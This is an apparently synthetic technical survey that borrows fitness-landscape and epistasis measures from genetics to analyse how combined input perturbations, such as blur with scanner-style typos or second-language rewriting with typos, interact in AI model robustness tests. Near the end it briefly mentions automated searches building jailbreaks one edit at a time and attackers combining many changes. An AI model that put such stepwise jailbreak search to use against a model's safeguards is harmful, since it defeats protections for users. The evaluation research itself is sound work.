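# Measuring how input changes interact in large models: additivity, ruggedness and the size of evaluations

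## Background: input changes as switches and model behaviour as a landscape

Robustness tests for large AI models change an input in a way that should not affect the correct response, such as adding a typo or rewording a question, and check whether the model still responds correctly. Many of these tests make one kind of change at a time. Real inputs often contain several changes at once, and a model that handles each one alone can still fail when they are combined.

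*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-VL, an openly released model that answers questions about images. The correct answer to a question about one photograph was "Black". Slightly blurring the photograph did not change the model's answer, and neither did swapping a few letters in the question for lookalikes that text-scanning software produces, such as 0 for o. With both changes together, the model answered "Brown". The same request had passed all 40 tests that changed only the image or only the text, and all 25 combinations at the highest strength. But among the 400 combinations in the full set, four that paired blur with scanner-style errors failed.

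A change of this kind is a perturbation, and each perturbation can be treated as a switch that is 0 when the change is absent and 1 when it is present. Two switches give four combinations (00, 10, 01 and 11), and n switches give 2^n, so ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Each combination has a score, such as right or wrong on a single question, accuracy on a whole benchmark, the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, or the log-odds of the correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else). The landscape is the function f that assigns a score to every combination, so f(10) is the score with the first switch on and the second off.

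How much a tester can learn from changing one thing at a time depends on the shape of this landscape. If it is additive, each switch moves the score by the same amount however the others are set. With twenty switches, the tester can then calculate the scores of the other million or so combinations from twenty-one scores, one for the unchanged input and one for each switch alone. If the landscape isn't additive, the tester may learn little from those twenty-one scores about the combinations nobody ran.

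### Wright's landscape and epistasis

The landscape picture comes from genetics. At the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in 1932, speakers in the session on evolution had to present their results without mathematics, according to the article *Adaptive multiscapes*. Sewall Wright, whose theory was heavily mathematical, drew a map instead. *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012) describes how he used contour lines, as on a topographical map, to show gene combinations of high adaptive value as peaks and those of low value as valleys. Selection pushes a population uphill. If there are several peaks, the population can get stuck on a low one, because every small step away from it leads down.

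Wright knew that the map was a drastic simplification. By his own conservative figures, an accurate one would have needed about 9,000 dimensions, and a flat contour plot makes the ground look continuous when it consists of separate combinations. The version that applies to language models has no contours. Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography*, start from L places in the genome, each with two possible states. That gives 2^L genotypes, and two genotypes are neighbours if they differ by exactly one mutation. Each mutation can occur against 2^(L-1) different backgrounds, and its effect may differ between them. Similarly, if a prompt has ten switches and one of them adds a typo, the typo has 512 effects, one for each setting of the other nine.

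When those effects disagree, geneticists speak of epistasis, a word that William Bateson and his collaborators introduced in 1907. Weinreich and colleagues explain it with genes that an experimenter disables. If two genes do successive jobs in one biochemical pathway, disabling both can do much less harm than the two separate harms would suggest, since the first loss has already stopped the pathway. If two genes do the same job and can stand in for each other, disabling both can do much more. A joint failure, in which a model passes each perturbation alone and fails the pair, has the outward form of the redundant genes. (Whether anything similar goes on inside the model is a separate matter, and the scores alone don't settle it.)

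### The interaction contrast

For two switches, one number captures the departure from additivity:

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

The contrast can be regrouped as [f(11) − f(01)] − [f(10) − f(00)], which is the effect of the first switch when the second is on, minus its effect when the second is off. If the two effects are equal, the contrast is zero. *Epistasis and constraints in fitness landscapes* (Ferretti, Weinreich and colleagues, 2015) uses the same formula for two mutations, with fitness on a logarithmic scale, because geneticists usually expect the effects of independent mutations on fitness to multiply rather than add.

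In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions by rule to resemble the writing of people who speak English as a second language (ESL), added random typos, or did both. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These results use the Mandarin-based rewriting rules and the highest of three typo rates.

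| Accuracy (%) | No typos | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 96.8 | 91.0 |
| Second-language-style English | 76.0 | 70.4 |

The rewriting alone lowers the score by 20.8 points, and the typos alone lower it by 5.8. If the two losses simply added, the score with both changes would be 70.2. The model scored 70.4, so the contrast is +0.2.

Two switches can relate in four ways, which the next table illustrates with invented scores. For each switch, the table gives its effect with the other switch off, then on.

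| Case | f(00) | f(10) | f(01) | f(11) | Effect of first switch | Effect of second switch | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90 | 80 | 85 | 75 | −10, then −10 | −5, then −5 | 0 |
| Change of size only | 90 | 80 | 85 | 60 | −10, then −25 | −5, then −20 | −15 |
| Sign interaction | 90 | 85 | 70 | 75 | −5, then +5 | −20, then −10 | +10 |
| Sign interaction in both directions | 90 | 75 | 75 | 88 | −15, then +13 | −15, then +13 | +28 |

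In the second row, each change always lowers the score, but lowers it more when the other is present. The combined loss is 30 points, while the separate losses add up to 15, so the pair is synergistic. If the last score had been 78 instead of 60, the combined loss would have been 12 and the pair would have been antagonistic. Biologists call both cases magnitude epistasis.

In the third row, one switch harms or helps depending on the setting of the other. For example, the first switch might add extra line breaks to a prompt, and the second might remove its separators. The extra line breaks slightly clutter a prompt that has separators, but they restore some structure to one that doesn't. Removing the separators does harm with or without the extra line breaks, so only the first switch's effect changes sign.

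The fourth row could describe a prompt that contains worked examples followed by a question. One switch changes the bracket style in the examples, and the other changes it in the question. Either change alone leaves the bracket styles mismatched, but making both changes makes them match again. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. It gives this landscape two peaks, 00 and 11, because flipping a single switch from either one lowers the score. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, a study of a bacterial protein, states the general rule that a landscape cannot have several peaks without reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere.

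In the case of the blurred photograph, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0 gives f(00) = f(10) = f(01) = 1 and f(11) = 0, so the contrast is −1. Each switch has no effect alone but lowers the score by 1 when the other is on. *Dynamic RNA Fitness Landscapes of a Group I Ribozyme* gives a test for sorting squares of four genotypes, based on whether the effect of either mutation has opposite signs with and without the other. Neither switch's effect does here, so by that test the joint failure is a change of size only. A model can therefore have many joint failures on a landscape with a single peak.

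A failure that appears only when two changes are combined may not require an interaction in any deeper sense. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a similar case: a model calls some donuts brown in the original image, and still brown if either the shading is altered or the question is reworded, but yellow if both are. For such failures, the paper measures the model's margin, the gap in log-probability between the best correct answer and the wrong answer it gave. Two perturbations can each reduce that margin but leave it positive, and together push it below zero. Of the 84,768 joint failures that could be classified this way, 83.5% were additive: the sum of the two separate effects was enough to change the answer. In the other 16.5%, the sum still favoured a correct answer, but the model failed anyway. Whether a joint failure counts as an interaction therefore depends on the scale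 on which the effects are added.

### Sensitivity is not ruggedness

Ruggedness concerns whether the effect of an input change depends on the other changes present. It differs from sensitivity, which is how much a small change moves a model's score and is often what people mean when they call a model "brittle". Ferretti and colleagues, following the theorist Stuart Kauffman, define ruggedness by the density of peaks. The review *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* likewise explains that roughly additive effects give a smooth landscape with few peaks, while strong epistasis can give many local peaks with valleys between them.

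GPT-5.2's four scores on the mathematics problems show that a model can be very sensitive to input changes even when their effects are very nearly additive. The model lost 26.4 points when both perturbations were on, a large drop for a few spelling and grammar changes that shouldn't affect the results. A tester who had measured the two changes separately could have predicted the combined loss to within about a fifth of a point by adding the separate losses. With the blurred photograph, neither change alone altered the answer, so separate tests would have measured a sensitivity of zero and wrongly predicted a pass when both changes were on.

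These two cases need care to compare because one landscape describes a benchmark and the other a single question. A benchmark's contrast is the average of its questions' contrasts, so a value near zero may mean that hardly any question shows an interaction, or that positive and negative interactions cancel. Wan and Wang give an example with four requests that a model answers correctly in their original form. Two survive a change to the image and two survive a change to the text, but only one request is in both pairs. Suppose that two of the four pass when both changes are made together. The contrast for the group is then +0.5, whichever two pass. But a joint failure has occurred only if the request that survived each change on its own now fails, and the average scores don't show whether it does. Additivity on a benchmark therefore helps to predict averages but is weaker evidence about any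 particular request.

### Where the analogy strains

A genome has numbered positions where mutations occur, but a prompt has no fixed list of sites, so someone has to decide what the switches are. Even a single switch such as "add typos" covers a vast number of different edits. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automated search for better prompts, doesn't use switches. Its method represents each prompt by its embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that a separate model computes from the text, and relates differences in accuracy to distance between embeddings. The standard biological statistic for ruggedness gave spurious negative correlations in this space, because it assumes one common average across the landscape, whereas the prompts fell into clusters by strategy, each with its own spread of accuracies. Unlike a count of switches, these distances also depend on which embedding model is used.

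Turning a switch "on" applies one particular version of an edit. In Wan and Wang's library each perturbation comes at four strengths, but a stronger version does not build on the weaker one. The typos at level four can fall on different words from those at level two, and a brightness change can brighten the image at one level and darken it at the next. This is part of why a request can pass at maximum strength and fail at a lower one.

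The order of edits can also matter, whereas mutations at two positions give the same genotype whichever came first. Liu and colleagues added typos after the second-language rewriting, so the "typo" switch acted on different text in the combined condition and did not make quite the same edit as it did alone. Perturbing an image and a question avoids this problem because each edit changes a separate input. Wan and Wang could use the same image file and the same question string in the single and combined tests.

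The most serious problem is that a perturbation may change the task. By definition it should leave the correct response the same, but researchers have to check that it does. For Wan and Wang's text edits, two annotators judged 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in every one. In Liu and colleagues' human checks, the rewritten prompts kept both the meaning and the key information only 60% to 73% of the time, depending on the rule set, and prompts with the heaviest typos did so 63% of the time. Those checks covered samples from six benchmarks, so they don't give a rate for GSM8K alone, but some of GPT-5.2's 26-point loss may well come from problems that no longer had the same answer, or any answer.

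Two perturbations that each preserve the correct answer can change it when combined, so checking each one separately is not enough either. For example, a photograph of a deep blue tennis court might have the caption "a blue court". The caption stays true if the court is faded to pale blue, and changing the caption to "a deep blue court" keeps it true of the original photograph. With both edits, the caption is false, and a model that labels it false is correct. Duan and colleagues used another model to judge whether the edits preserved the correct answer. In 8.3% of the suspected joint failures, it judged that the combination had changed the correct answer although neither edit alone had. In such cases the interaction comes from the task, but a tester who counts changed outputs will attribute it to the model.

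Researchers can take any of three views of these landscapes. The first is that effects mostly add up, so tests of single changes predict most of what happens when changes are combined. The second is that model behaviour is rugged, meaning that the effect of each change depends so much on which others are present that single-change tests are a poor guide. The third is that much of the apparent ruggedness comes from measurement (the choice of scale, noise in the scores and perturbations that alter the task) and would shrink with better measurement.

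## Tools for measuring interaction and ruggedness

With two switches, one interaction contrast describes the whole departure from additivity. Three switches have six such contrasts, one for each pair in each setting of the remaining switch, and ten switches have 11,520. To compare landscapes of that size, researchers have to summarize the contrasts in a few numbers, and biologists have proposed many ways to do this. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,673 papers, found over a hundred candidate measures and kept 20. Most of them build on a few ideas, which an invented example with three switches can illustrate.

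Suppose a model answers benchmark questions from a prompt with clear separators between its parts. The first switch adds typos, the second removes the separators, and the third adds extra line breaks.

| Changes present | Setting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 90 |
| Typos | 100 | 80 |
| No separators | 010 | 84 |
| Line breaks | 001 | 88 |
| Typos, no separators | 110 | 60 |
| Typos, line breaks | 101 | 78 |
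| No separators, line breaks | 011 | 86 |
| All three | 111 | 66 |

From these eight scores, a tester can work out the effect of each change in all four settings of the other two.

| Change | Others off | One other on | Both others on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | −10 | −24 (no separators), −10 (line breaks) | −20 | −16 |
| No separators | −6 | −20 (typos), −2 (line breaks) | −12 | −10 |
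| Line breaks | −2 | −2 (typos), +2 (no separators) | +6 | +1 |

Typos always lower accuracy, by 10 to 24 points, and removing the separators always lowers it too. Adding line breaks lowers accuracy by 2 points in a prompt with separators but raises it by 2 or 6 points in a prompt without them.

### Sign interactions, peaks and uphill paths

One way to summarise the second table is to count how often an effect changes sign. Szendro, Schenk and colleagues (2012) did this in *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* for every square of four genotypes that differ at only two places. They recorded the fraction of squares in which one mutation's effect changes sign and the fraction in which both do. The prompt example has six squares. In two of them, the line breaks switch from harmful to helpful while removing the separators stays harmful. There is no square in which both effects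 change sign.

A tester can also count pairs of switches instead of squares. Here one of the three pairs has a sign interaction, so the share is again one third. In larger landscapes the two shares can differ a lot, because a pair may have a sign interaction in only a few settings of the other switches.

Each square needs only four scores, so a random sample of squares is enough to estimate the fraction. The fraction also changes little when data are missing. When Huang and colleagues deleted half the genotypes from synthetic landscapes, the fraction of squares with sign changes in both directions went from 18.9% to 17.7%. A measure of how easily uphill steps lead to the highest peak fell from 0.67 to 0.32, because each missing genotype breaks every path through it.

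Counts of sign changes depend only on which of two scores is higher. They therefore stay the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking logarithms. The drawback is that small and large effects count equally. The sign interaction in the example comes from effects of 2 to 6 points, while the much larger interaction between typos and missing separators doesn't register at all. (With noisy scores, a 2-point effect can also easily come out with the wrong sign.)

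The number of local peaks also depends only on the order of the scores. Confirming one peak takes n + 1 scores, one for the combination itself and one for each neighbour, while counting all the peaks requires scoring every combination. The example has one peak, the unaltered prompt. It could not have more, because a landscape with several peaks must contain a two-way sign change and this one has none.

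Ferretti and colleagues suggest also counting sinks, which are combinations from which every single flip raises the score. Sinks may well be the more useful count for robustness testing. The example has one sink, the prompt with typos and missing separators, where accuracy is 60%. Adding the line breaks as well raises accuracy to 66%, so a tester who tried only the clean prompt and the prompt with all the changes would overestimate the worst-case accuracy by 6 points.

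Biologists also count uphill paths, on which every step raises fitness. Szendro and colleagues count the shortest uphill paths to the fittest genotype from the genotype that differs from it at every site. All n! orders of the steps are uphill in an additive landscape, compared with an average of one in a landscape of random values, whatever its size. In the example, the changes to the fully altered prompt can be undone one at a time in six orders. Accuracy rises at every step in three of them, but removing the line breaks first lowers it.

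### Roughness against slope, and the correlation of effects

Measures that use the size of the effects give a fuller picture, provided that accuracy points are a sensible unit to add in. The roughness-to-slope ratio starts from the additive landscape that fits the scores best by least squares:

fit(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ

The slope s is the average of |a₁|, …, |aₙ|, and the roughness r is the root-mean-square gap between the real scores and the fitted ones. When the tester has every score, the fitted effects equal the average effects in the table, so the slope is (16 + 10 + 1)/3 = 9 points. The gaps range from 0.5 points, with all three changes present, to 5.5 points, for typos with missing separators, where the fitted score is 65.5 and the real score is 60. Their root mean square is 3.43, so r/s is 0.38. The ratio is 0 for an additive landscape and has no upper limit.

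Ferretti and colleagues propose a different measure, γ (gamma). It is the correlation between a switch's effect in one setting and the same switch's effect after one other switch has flipped. If each flip counts in both directions, on and off, the average effect is zero, and the correlation reduces to a ratio:

γ = (average product of the two effects) / (average squared effect)

In the example, γ is 118/150.7, or 0.78. Additive landscapes have γ = 1, and landscapes of random values have γ close to 0. If interactions change only the size of effects and never their sign, γ cannot be negative. It reaches −1 when every flip exactly reverses the effects of all the other switches.

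The measure also works for one switch at a time. In the example, γ is 0.87 for typos, 0.68 for the separators and exactly 0 for the line breaks, so knowing what line breaks do in one setting doesn't help predict what they do in the next. This isn't visible in the overall figure, because large effects dominate it. Ferretti and colleagues also define a version that uses only the signs of effects. It equals 1 minus the fraction of squares with a sign change in one direction, minus twice the fraction with sign changes in both, which gives 0.67 here.

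Both r/s and γ are useful for comparing landscapes only if the landscapes have the same number of switches. Suppose the tester adds a fourth switch that never has any effect, such as an extra space that the model's software strips out. The average slope falls and the roughness doesn't change, so r/s rises from 0.38 to 0.51 and the landscape looks rougher. But γ also rises, from 0.78 to 0.86, which makes the landscape look smoother, because flipping the useless switch never changes the effects of the other switches. Szendro and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting larger landscapes into all their subsets of four mutations and averaging over those.

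### Walsh coefficients and the order of an interaction

The measures so far don't distinguish a landscape built from many pair interactions from one in which five switches have to come together. Walsh coefficients do. For a set S of switches, the coefficient is

f̂(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σₓ f(x) ∏_{i∈S} (−1)^{xᵢ}

The product is +1 when an even number of the switches in S are on and −1 when an odd number are. For typos alone, the tester adds the four scores without typos (348), subtracts the four with typos (284) and divides by eight, which gives 8, half the average loss of 16 points from typos. For typos and separators together, the tester adds the four scores with both changes or neither (304), subtracts the four with exactly one (328) and divides by eight, which gives −3. Multiplying −3 by 4 gives −12, the average of the pair's two interaction contrasts, −14 without line breaks and −10 with them. In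 general, multiplying f̂(S) by (−2) to the power |S|, where |S| is the number of switches in S, gives the interaction averaged over all settings of the other switches.

| Switches in S | f̂(S) | f̂(S)² | Averaged over all settings | Counted from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 8 | 64 | −16 | −10 |
| Separators | 5 | 25 | −10 | −6 |
| Line breaks | −0.5 | 0.25 | +1 | −2 |
| Typos, separators | −3 | 9 | −12 | −14 |
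| Typos, line breaks | 0.5 | 0.25 | +2 | 0 |
| Separators, line breaks | 1.5 | 2.25 | +6 | +4 |
| All three | −0.5 | 0.25 | +4 | +4 |

The squared coefficients add up to 101, the variance of the eight scores, so the variance can be divided by the number of switches involved. Single switches account for 89.25 of it (88.4%), pairs for 11.5 (11.4%) and the three-way interaction for 0.25 (0.2%). Szendro and colleagues note that this is the same calculation as the analysis of variance that biologists already use.

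The order shares also determine how quickly scores become unrelated as prompts move apart. Let ρ(d) be the correlation between the scores of two combinations that differ in d switches. For d = 1, take a random combination and flip one randomly chosen switch. The product in the formula for f̂(S) changes sign if the flipped switch belongs to S, which has probability |S|/n, and otherwise stays the same. Multiplying its values before and after the flip therefore gives, on average,

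(1 − |S|/n) − |S|/n = 1 − 2|S|/n

Terms that mix two different sets average to zero. The covariance between neighbouring scores is therefore the sum of f̂(S)²(1 − 2|S|/n) over all non-empty sets. Dividing by the variance, which is the sum of f̂(S)², leaves

ρ(1) = 1 − (2/n) × (mean order, weighted by variance)

In the example, the mean order is 0.884 × 1 + 0.114 × 2 + 0.002 × 3, or about 1.12, so ρ(1) is 0.25. An additive landscape has a mean order of 1, so its ρ(1) with three switches is 0.33. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give a formula for ρ at every distance. For the example, ρ is −0.33 at distance two and −0.77 at distance three, compared with −0.33 and −1 for an additive landscape.

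The correlation between neighbouring prompts is 0.25 in the example, where the maximum for three switches is 0.33. With 20 switches, an additive landscape would have a correlation of 0.90, and one with the same order shares as the example would have 0.89. A tester would need very precise scores to tell these values apart, so a high autocorrelation is weak evidence of additivity when there are many switches. Autocorrelation is still practical to measure because it requires only a sample of pairs at each distance. Ferretti and colleagues show that γ can be calculated from the same data, as (ρ(1) − ρ(2))/(1 − ρ(1)).

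They also express γ through the order shares, with Wₖ for the share of order k:

γ = 1 − 2 Σ k(k − 1)Wₖ / ((n − 1) Σ kWₖ)

Because of the factor k(k − 1), interactions among many switches lower γ much more than pair interactions with the same variance. The share of variance beyond order one, 11.6% in the example, gives all interactions the same weight.

Order shares are also incomplete because, as Neidhart and colleagues stress, they determine neither the number of peaks nor the kind of interaction. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) likewise notes that sign interactions depend on the individual coefficients. Two invented landscapes, each with two switches, illustrate this. Their scores for 00, 10, 01 and 11 are 86, 64, 64 and 66 in the first and 84, 58, 70 and 68 in the second. Both have 58.1% of their variance in single effects and 41.9% in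 the interaction, but the first has two peaks, at 00 and 11, and the second has only one. A tester who wants to know whether a step-by-step search can get stuck therefore also has to look at whether each step raises or lowers the score.

### Averages over all settings or differences from one input

The last column of the table of coefficients comes from a different definition, in which everything starts from one reference input:

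I_S = Σ_{S′⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|S′|} f(S′)

Here f(S′) is the score with exactly the switches in S′ on. For one switch, the formula gives its effect on the clean prompt. For two, it gives the interaction contrast with everything else off. For three, it gives the change in a pair's contrast when the third is turned on. The two definitions can give effects with opposite signs. For example, line breaks lower accuracy by 2 points in the clean prompt but raise it by 1 point on average.

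Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015) show in *The context-dependence of mutations* that measuring effects from a single reference and averaging them over all settings are versions of the same transform. They give an example from a protein that binds a small peptide. One mutation in the protein weakens binding by 2.05 kilocalories per mole when everything else is normal, but strengthens it by 1.71 when the peptide carries a certain mutation of its own. Averaged over all settings, the protein mutation weakens binding by only 0.23. They conclude that the mutation is a conditional determinant of binding rather than a general one, and that averaging gives a more informative picture of the system as a whole.

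The reference-based terms need few scores. Calculating all the pair terms takes only the scores for the clean prompt, each change alone and each pair. The terms also add back up to the scores. For the prompt with all three changes, the single effects predict 90 − 10 − 6 − 2 = 72, which is 6 points above the real score of 66. The pair terms bring the prediction down to 62, which is 4 points too low, and the three-way term adds the missing 4 points. Poelwijk and colleagues warn that finding no interactions at a low order doesn't rule out interactions at a higher one, which matters for any test that stops at pairs.

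The choice between the definitions should depend on which inputs a tester cares about. Poelwijk and colleagues object to averaging over every genotype in a large system, since most would not function. Prompts raise a similar problem. With 20 possible changes, 88% of all combinations include between 7 and 13 of them, and only 0.13% include three or fewer, so a full average mostly describes prompts that hardly anyone would write. For ordinary users, who may make two or three of the 20 changes, terms counted from the clean prompt (or averages over lightly altered prompts) are probably more useful. For an attacker who deliberately combines many changes, the clean prompt may be a poor reference point.

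### Model landscapes for comparison

Researchers compare these numbers with values from artificial landscapes whose structure they know, because none of the measures has a natural cut-off above which a landscape counts as rugged.

The additive landscape is the smooth extreme. At the other extreme, every combination gets an independent random score, so that knowing one score reveals nothing about its neighbours. Biologists call this the House of Cards model. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive its expected number of peaks in a few lines. A combination has n neighbours, and it is a peak if its score is the highest of the n + 1. Any of them is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of peaks is

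2ⁿ/(n + 1)

The formula gives 2 peaks for three switches, 93 for ten and about 50,000 for twenty. Wright and Ronald Fisher disagreed about how common peaks would be in landscapes with many dimensions, and in this model both were right. Wright expected vast numbers of peaks, and the number does grow without limit as switches are added. Fisher thought peaks would be rare, since a genotype would have to be fitter than its neighbours in every dimension at once, and the fraction of combinations that are peaks does shrink to zero.

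| Measure, three switches | Additive | Prompt example | Random scores (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance: single, pair, three-way (%) | 100, 0, 0 | 88.4, 11.4, 0.2 | 42.9, 42.9, 14.3 |
| ρ(1) | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| γ | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Squares with a one-way sign change | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Squares with a two-way sign change | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Local peaks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On most rows, the example is much closer to the additive end. The exception is one-way sign changes, which are as common as in random scores because the line breaks have such small effects that even modest interactions can reverse them.

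Two other models produce landscapes between these extremes. In Kauffman's NK model, each of N switches contributes to the score an amount that depends on its own state and the states of K other switches. The model draws a random value for each possible combination of these states. The landscape is additive when K = 0, becomes more rugged as K increases, and is fully random when K = N − 1. As a rough rule, Ferretti and colleagues give γ ≈ 1 − K/(N − 1). Neidhart and colleagues calculated the exact share of variance from each order of interaction. With K = 1, on average two thirds of the variance comes from single switches and one third from pairs. With K = 2, the shares are 43% from single switches, 43% from pairs and 14% from triples. In general, no interaction involves more than K + 1 switches. How the model picks each switch's K partners affects the number of peaks but not these shares.

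The Rough Mount Fuji model adds random scores to a steady slope:

f(x) = η(x) − c·d(x, x₀)

Here d counts the switches that differ from a reference combination x₀, each of which lowers the score by c points, and η is a separate random amount for every combination. Ruggedness depends on the ratio of c to the spread of η. Suppose ten switches each lower the score by 3 points and the random part has a standard deviation of 3 points. Each flip also replaces one random amount with another, and that change is often larger than 3 points. γ is therefore only 0.33, even though single effects account for about 72% of the variance, which would suggest a fairly smooth landscape.

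The two models differ in how much a tester can predict about untested prompts. In an NK landscape with K = 1, a tester who has measured every pair of changes can calculate all the other scores. In a Rough Mount Fuji landscape, the random part of a combination's score stays unknown until someone tests that combination. Independent measurement errors on top of a simple slope would produce data of the same form, so a good fit to the Rough Mount Fuji model doesn't by itself show that the ruggedness is real.

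### What measured biological landscapes look like

Szendro and colleagues applied the same measures to ten landscapes in which experimenters had built all or most combinations of four to nine mutations. The table shows six of these landscapes, with averages over subsets of four mutations.

| Mutations | Single-effect share (%) | r/s | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive reference | 100 | 0 | 1 |
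| Four beneficial, *Methylobacterium* | 98.9 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Five beneficial, *E. coli* | 94.2 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| Five for antibiotic resistance, one gene | 89.4 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Six harmful, yeast | 65.8 | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Eight harmful, a mould | 54.7 | 1.30 | 2.6 |
| Nine in a tobacco enzyme | 37.6 | 1.32 | 2.7 |
| Random reference | 26.7 | 2.42 | 3.2 |

The landscapes range from almost perfectly additive to very rugged, and much of the difference is associated with how the experimenters chose the mutations. Landscapes were smooth when the mutations were already known to work well together and rough when each mutation was harmful on its own. Prompt landscapes call for the same caution, because perturbations picked for combining into a successful attack are a different sample from common typing mistakes, and the ruggedness measured on either sample can't be taken as the ruggedness of the model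 as a whole.

Szendro and colleagues also warn against plotting the average score against the number of changes, a tempting shortcut in robustness work. In the prompt example, average accuracy is 90% with no changes, 84% with one, 74.7% with two and 66% with three. This is close to a straight line and looks additive, but the averages don't show that accuracy ranges from 60% to 86% among the prompts with two changes.

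Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes*, summarize the early measurements as showing some epistasis but nothing close to random scores. They consider the Rough Mount Fuji model, a slope plus random scores, the best simple description. The order shares only partly support this. Neidhart and colleagues found that this model fits the yeast landscape well, but that the mould landscape needs an extra component of pair interactions. An earlier analysis of the mould, based on counting uphill paths, had found the simpler model adequate. Neidhart and colleagues also had error estimates for the mould, and measurement error was too small to explain the random component.

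Those landscapes had at most a few hundred genotypes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured one with over 260,000. They edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli*, producing nearly all of the 4⁹ possible sequences, and grew the bacteria in an antibiotic that targets the gene's product. The connected part of the landscape that they analysed had 135,178 variants and 514 peaks. Most of the peaks were low, with 408 below the fitness of the unedited bacterium. But when the researchers simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, 76.5% ended on one of the 74 highest peaks (14% of all peaks), whereas Wright's worry implies that most should get stuck on low ones.

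The explanation is that the high peaks can be reached from far more variants than the low ones. A typical low peak could be reached from 28 variants, and a typical high peak from 69% of the landscape. Most of the variants that led to one high peak also led to others, so a walk that missed one could usually still reach another. One position in the protein seems to account for much of this pattern. Nearly all working variants have one of two similar amino acids there, and 78% of the walks that ended on a high peak began by acquiring one of them. The landscape therefore has a strong overall trend towards a high region, and most of the low peaks are small bumps that few paths lead to. This trend exists alongside quite a lot of local interaction. In 12.5% of the pairs of mutations, each mutation's effect changed sign when the other was present.

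In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes by Adaptive Walks*, Li and Zhang (2025) reproduced the result but disputed how surprising it was. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that a maximally rugged landscape would have about as many peaks as the one they had measured. Li and Zhang found an error in that estimate and shuffled the fitness values for comparison. The real landscape had only 8.7% as many peaks as the shuffled ones, or 34.6% when they shuffled only the working variants. They also ran the same walks on five other measured landscapes. Across all six, the chance of ending among the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%, and was generally no higher than in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and ruggedness. Higher peaks could be reached from more starting points in every landscape, but ruggedness affected the outcome far more.

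Li and Zhang's correction makes the easy climb less paradoxical, since the landscape was less rugged than it first appeared. Climbing a landscape is still different from predicting it, because a search needs only some step that improves the score, while a prediction needs the size of every effect in settings nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues found that machine-learning models predict fitness less accurately on more rugged landscapes. An automated search that improves a prompt or builds a jailbreak one edit at a time can therefore succeed even where effects aren't additive, and its success is weak evidence about whether single-change tests would have predicted the result.

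Finding some high peak is also easier than following a particular route. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The virus could have acquired these mutations one by one in about 1.3 trillion orders, but no order strengthened the protein's binding to human cells at every step. The study's researchers concluded that the variant had spread because it evaded the immune system, so binding strength was the wrong measure of fitness.

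## The view that combined effects mostly add up

If effects are strictly additive, 21 scores are enough to predict every combination of twenty switches. In a more cautious version of this view, pairs of changes can interact, but interactions among three or more should be small. Prediction then takes 211 scores (the clean input, every single change and every pair). The evidence is better for the cautious version than for strict additivity.

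### Second-language English with typos

GPT-5.2's losses on GSM8K, which added up almost exactly, come from a much larger experiment. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The rewriting imitated beginners from eight language backgrounds, and each background was paired with three typo rates, giving 24 combinations per model on each benchmark.

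Three of the six benchmarks have fixed answers: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). The other three score free responses. IFEval uses rules to check whether a response follows its instructions, while AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench use another model to judge quality.

For each combination, the researchers calculated an interaction score:

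δ = (loss from rewriting + loss from typos) − loss from both

This equals the interaction contrast, so a positive value means the two changes together do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives averages in percentage points, except for MT-Bench, where they are in the judge's points. The judge gave the four models between 3.5 and 4.4 points on clean prompts.

| Benchmark | Average δ (standard deviation) | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek | Qwen | LLaMA |
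|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.1 (5.7) | – | – | – | – |
| MMLU | +3.2 (4.7) | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +11.2 |
| IFEval | +1.0 (5.4) | +8.4 | −6.3 | +9.8 | +0.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | −1.8 (2.2) | −5.1 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| MT-Bench (judge's points) | −0.03 (0.16) | −0.21 | −0.15 | +0.12 | −0.03 |

On HellaSwag, all four models had small positive values. The overall MMLU figures and the GPT-5.2 figure follow from the published accuracies. One version of the paper lists GPT-5.2 at +10.8 on MMLU, but the accuracies in its table don't support that. The stated spread for GSM8K also looks too large, since no combination in the table of accuracies is more than about 4 points from additive.

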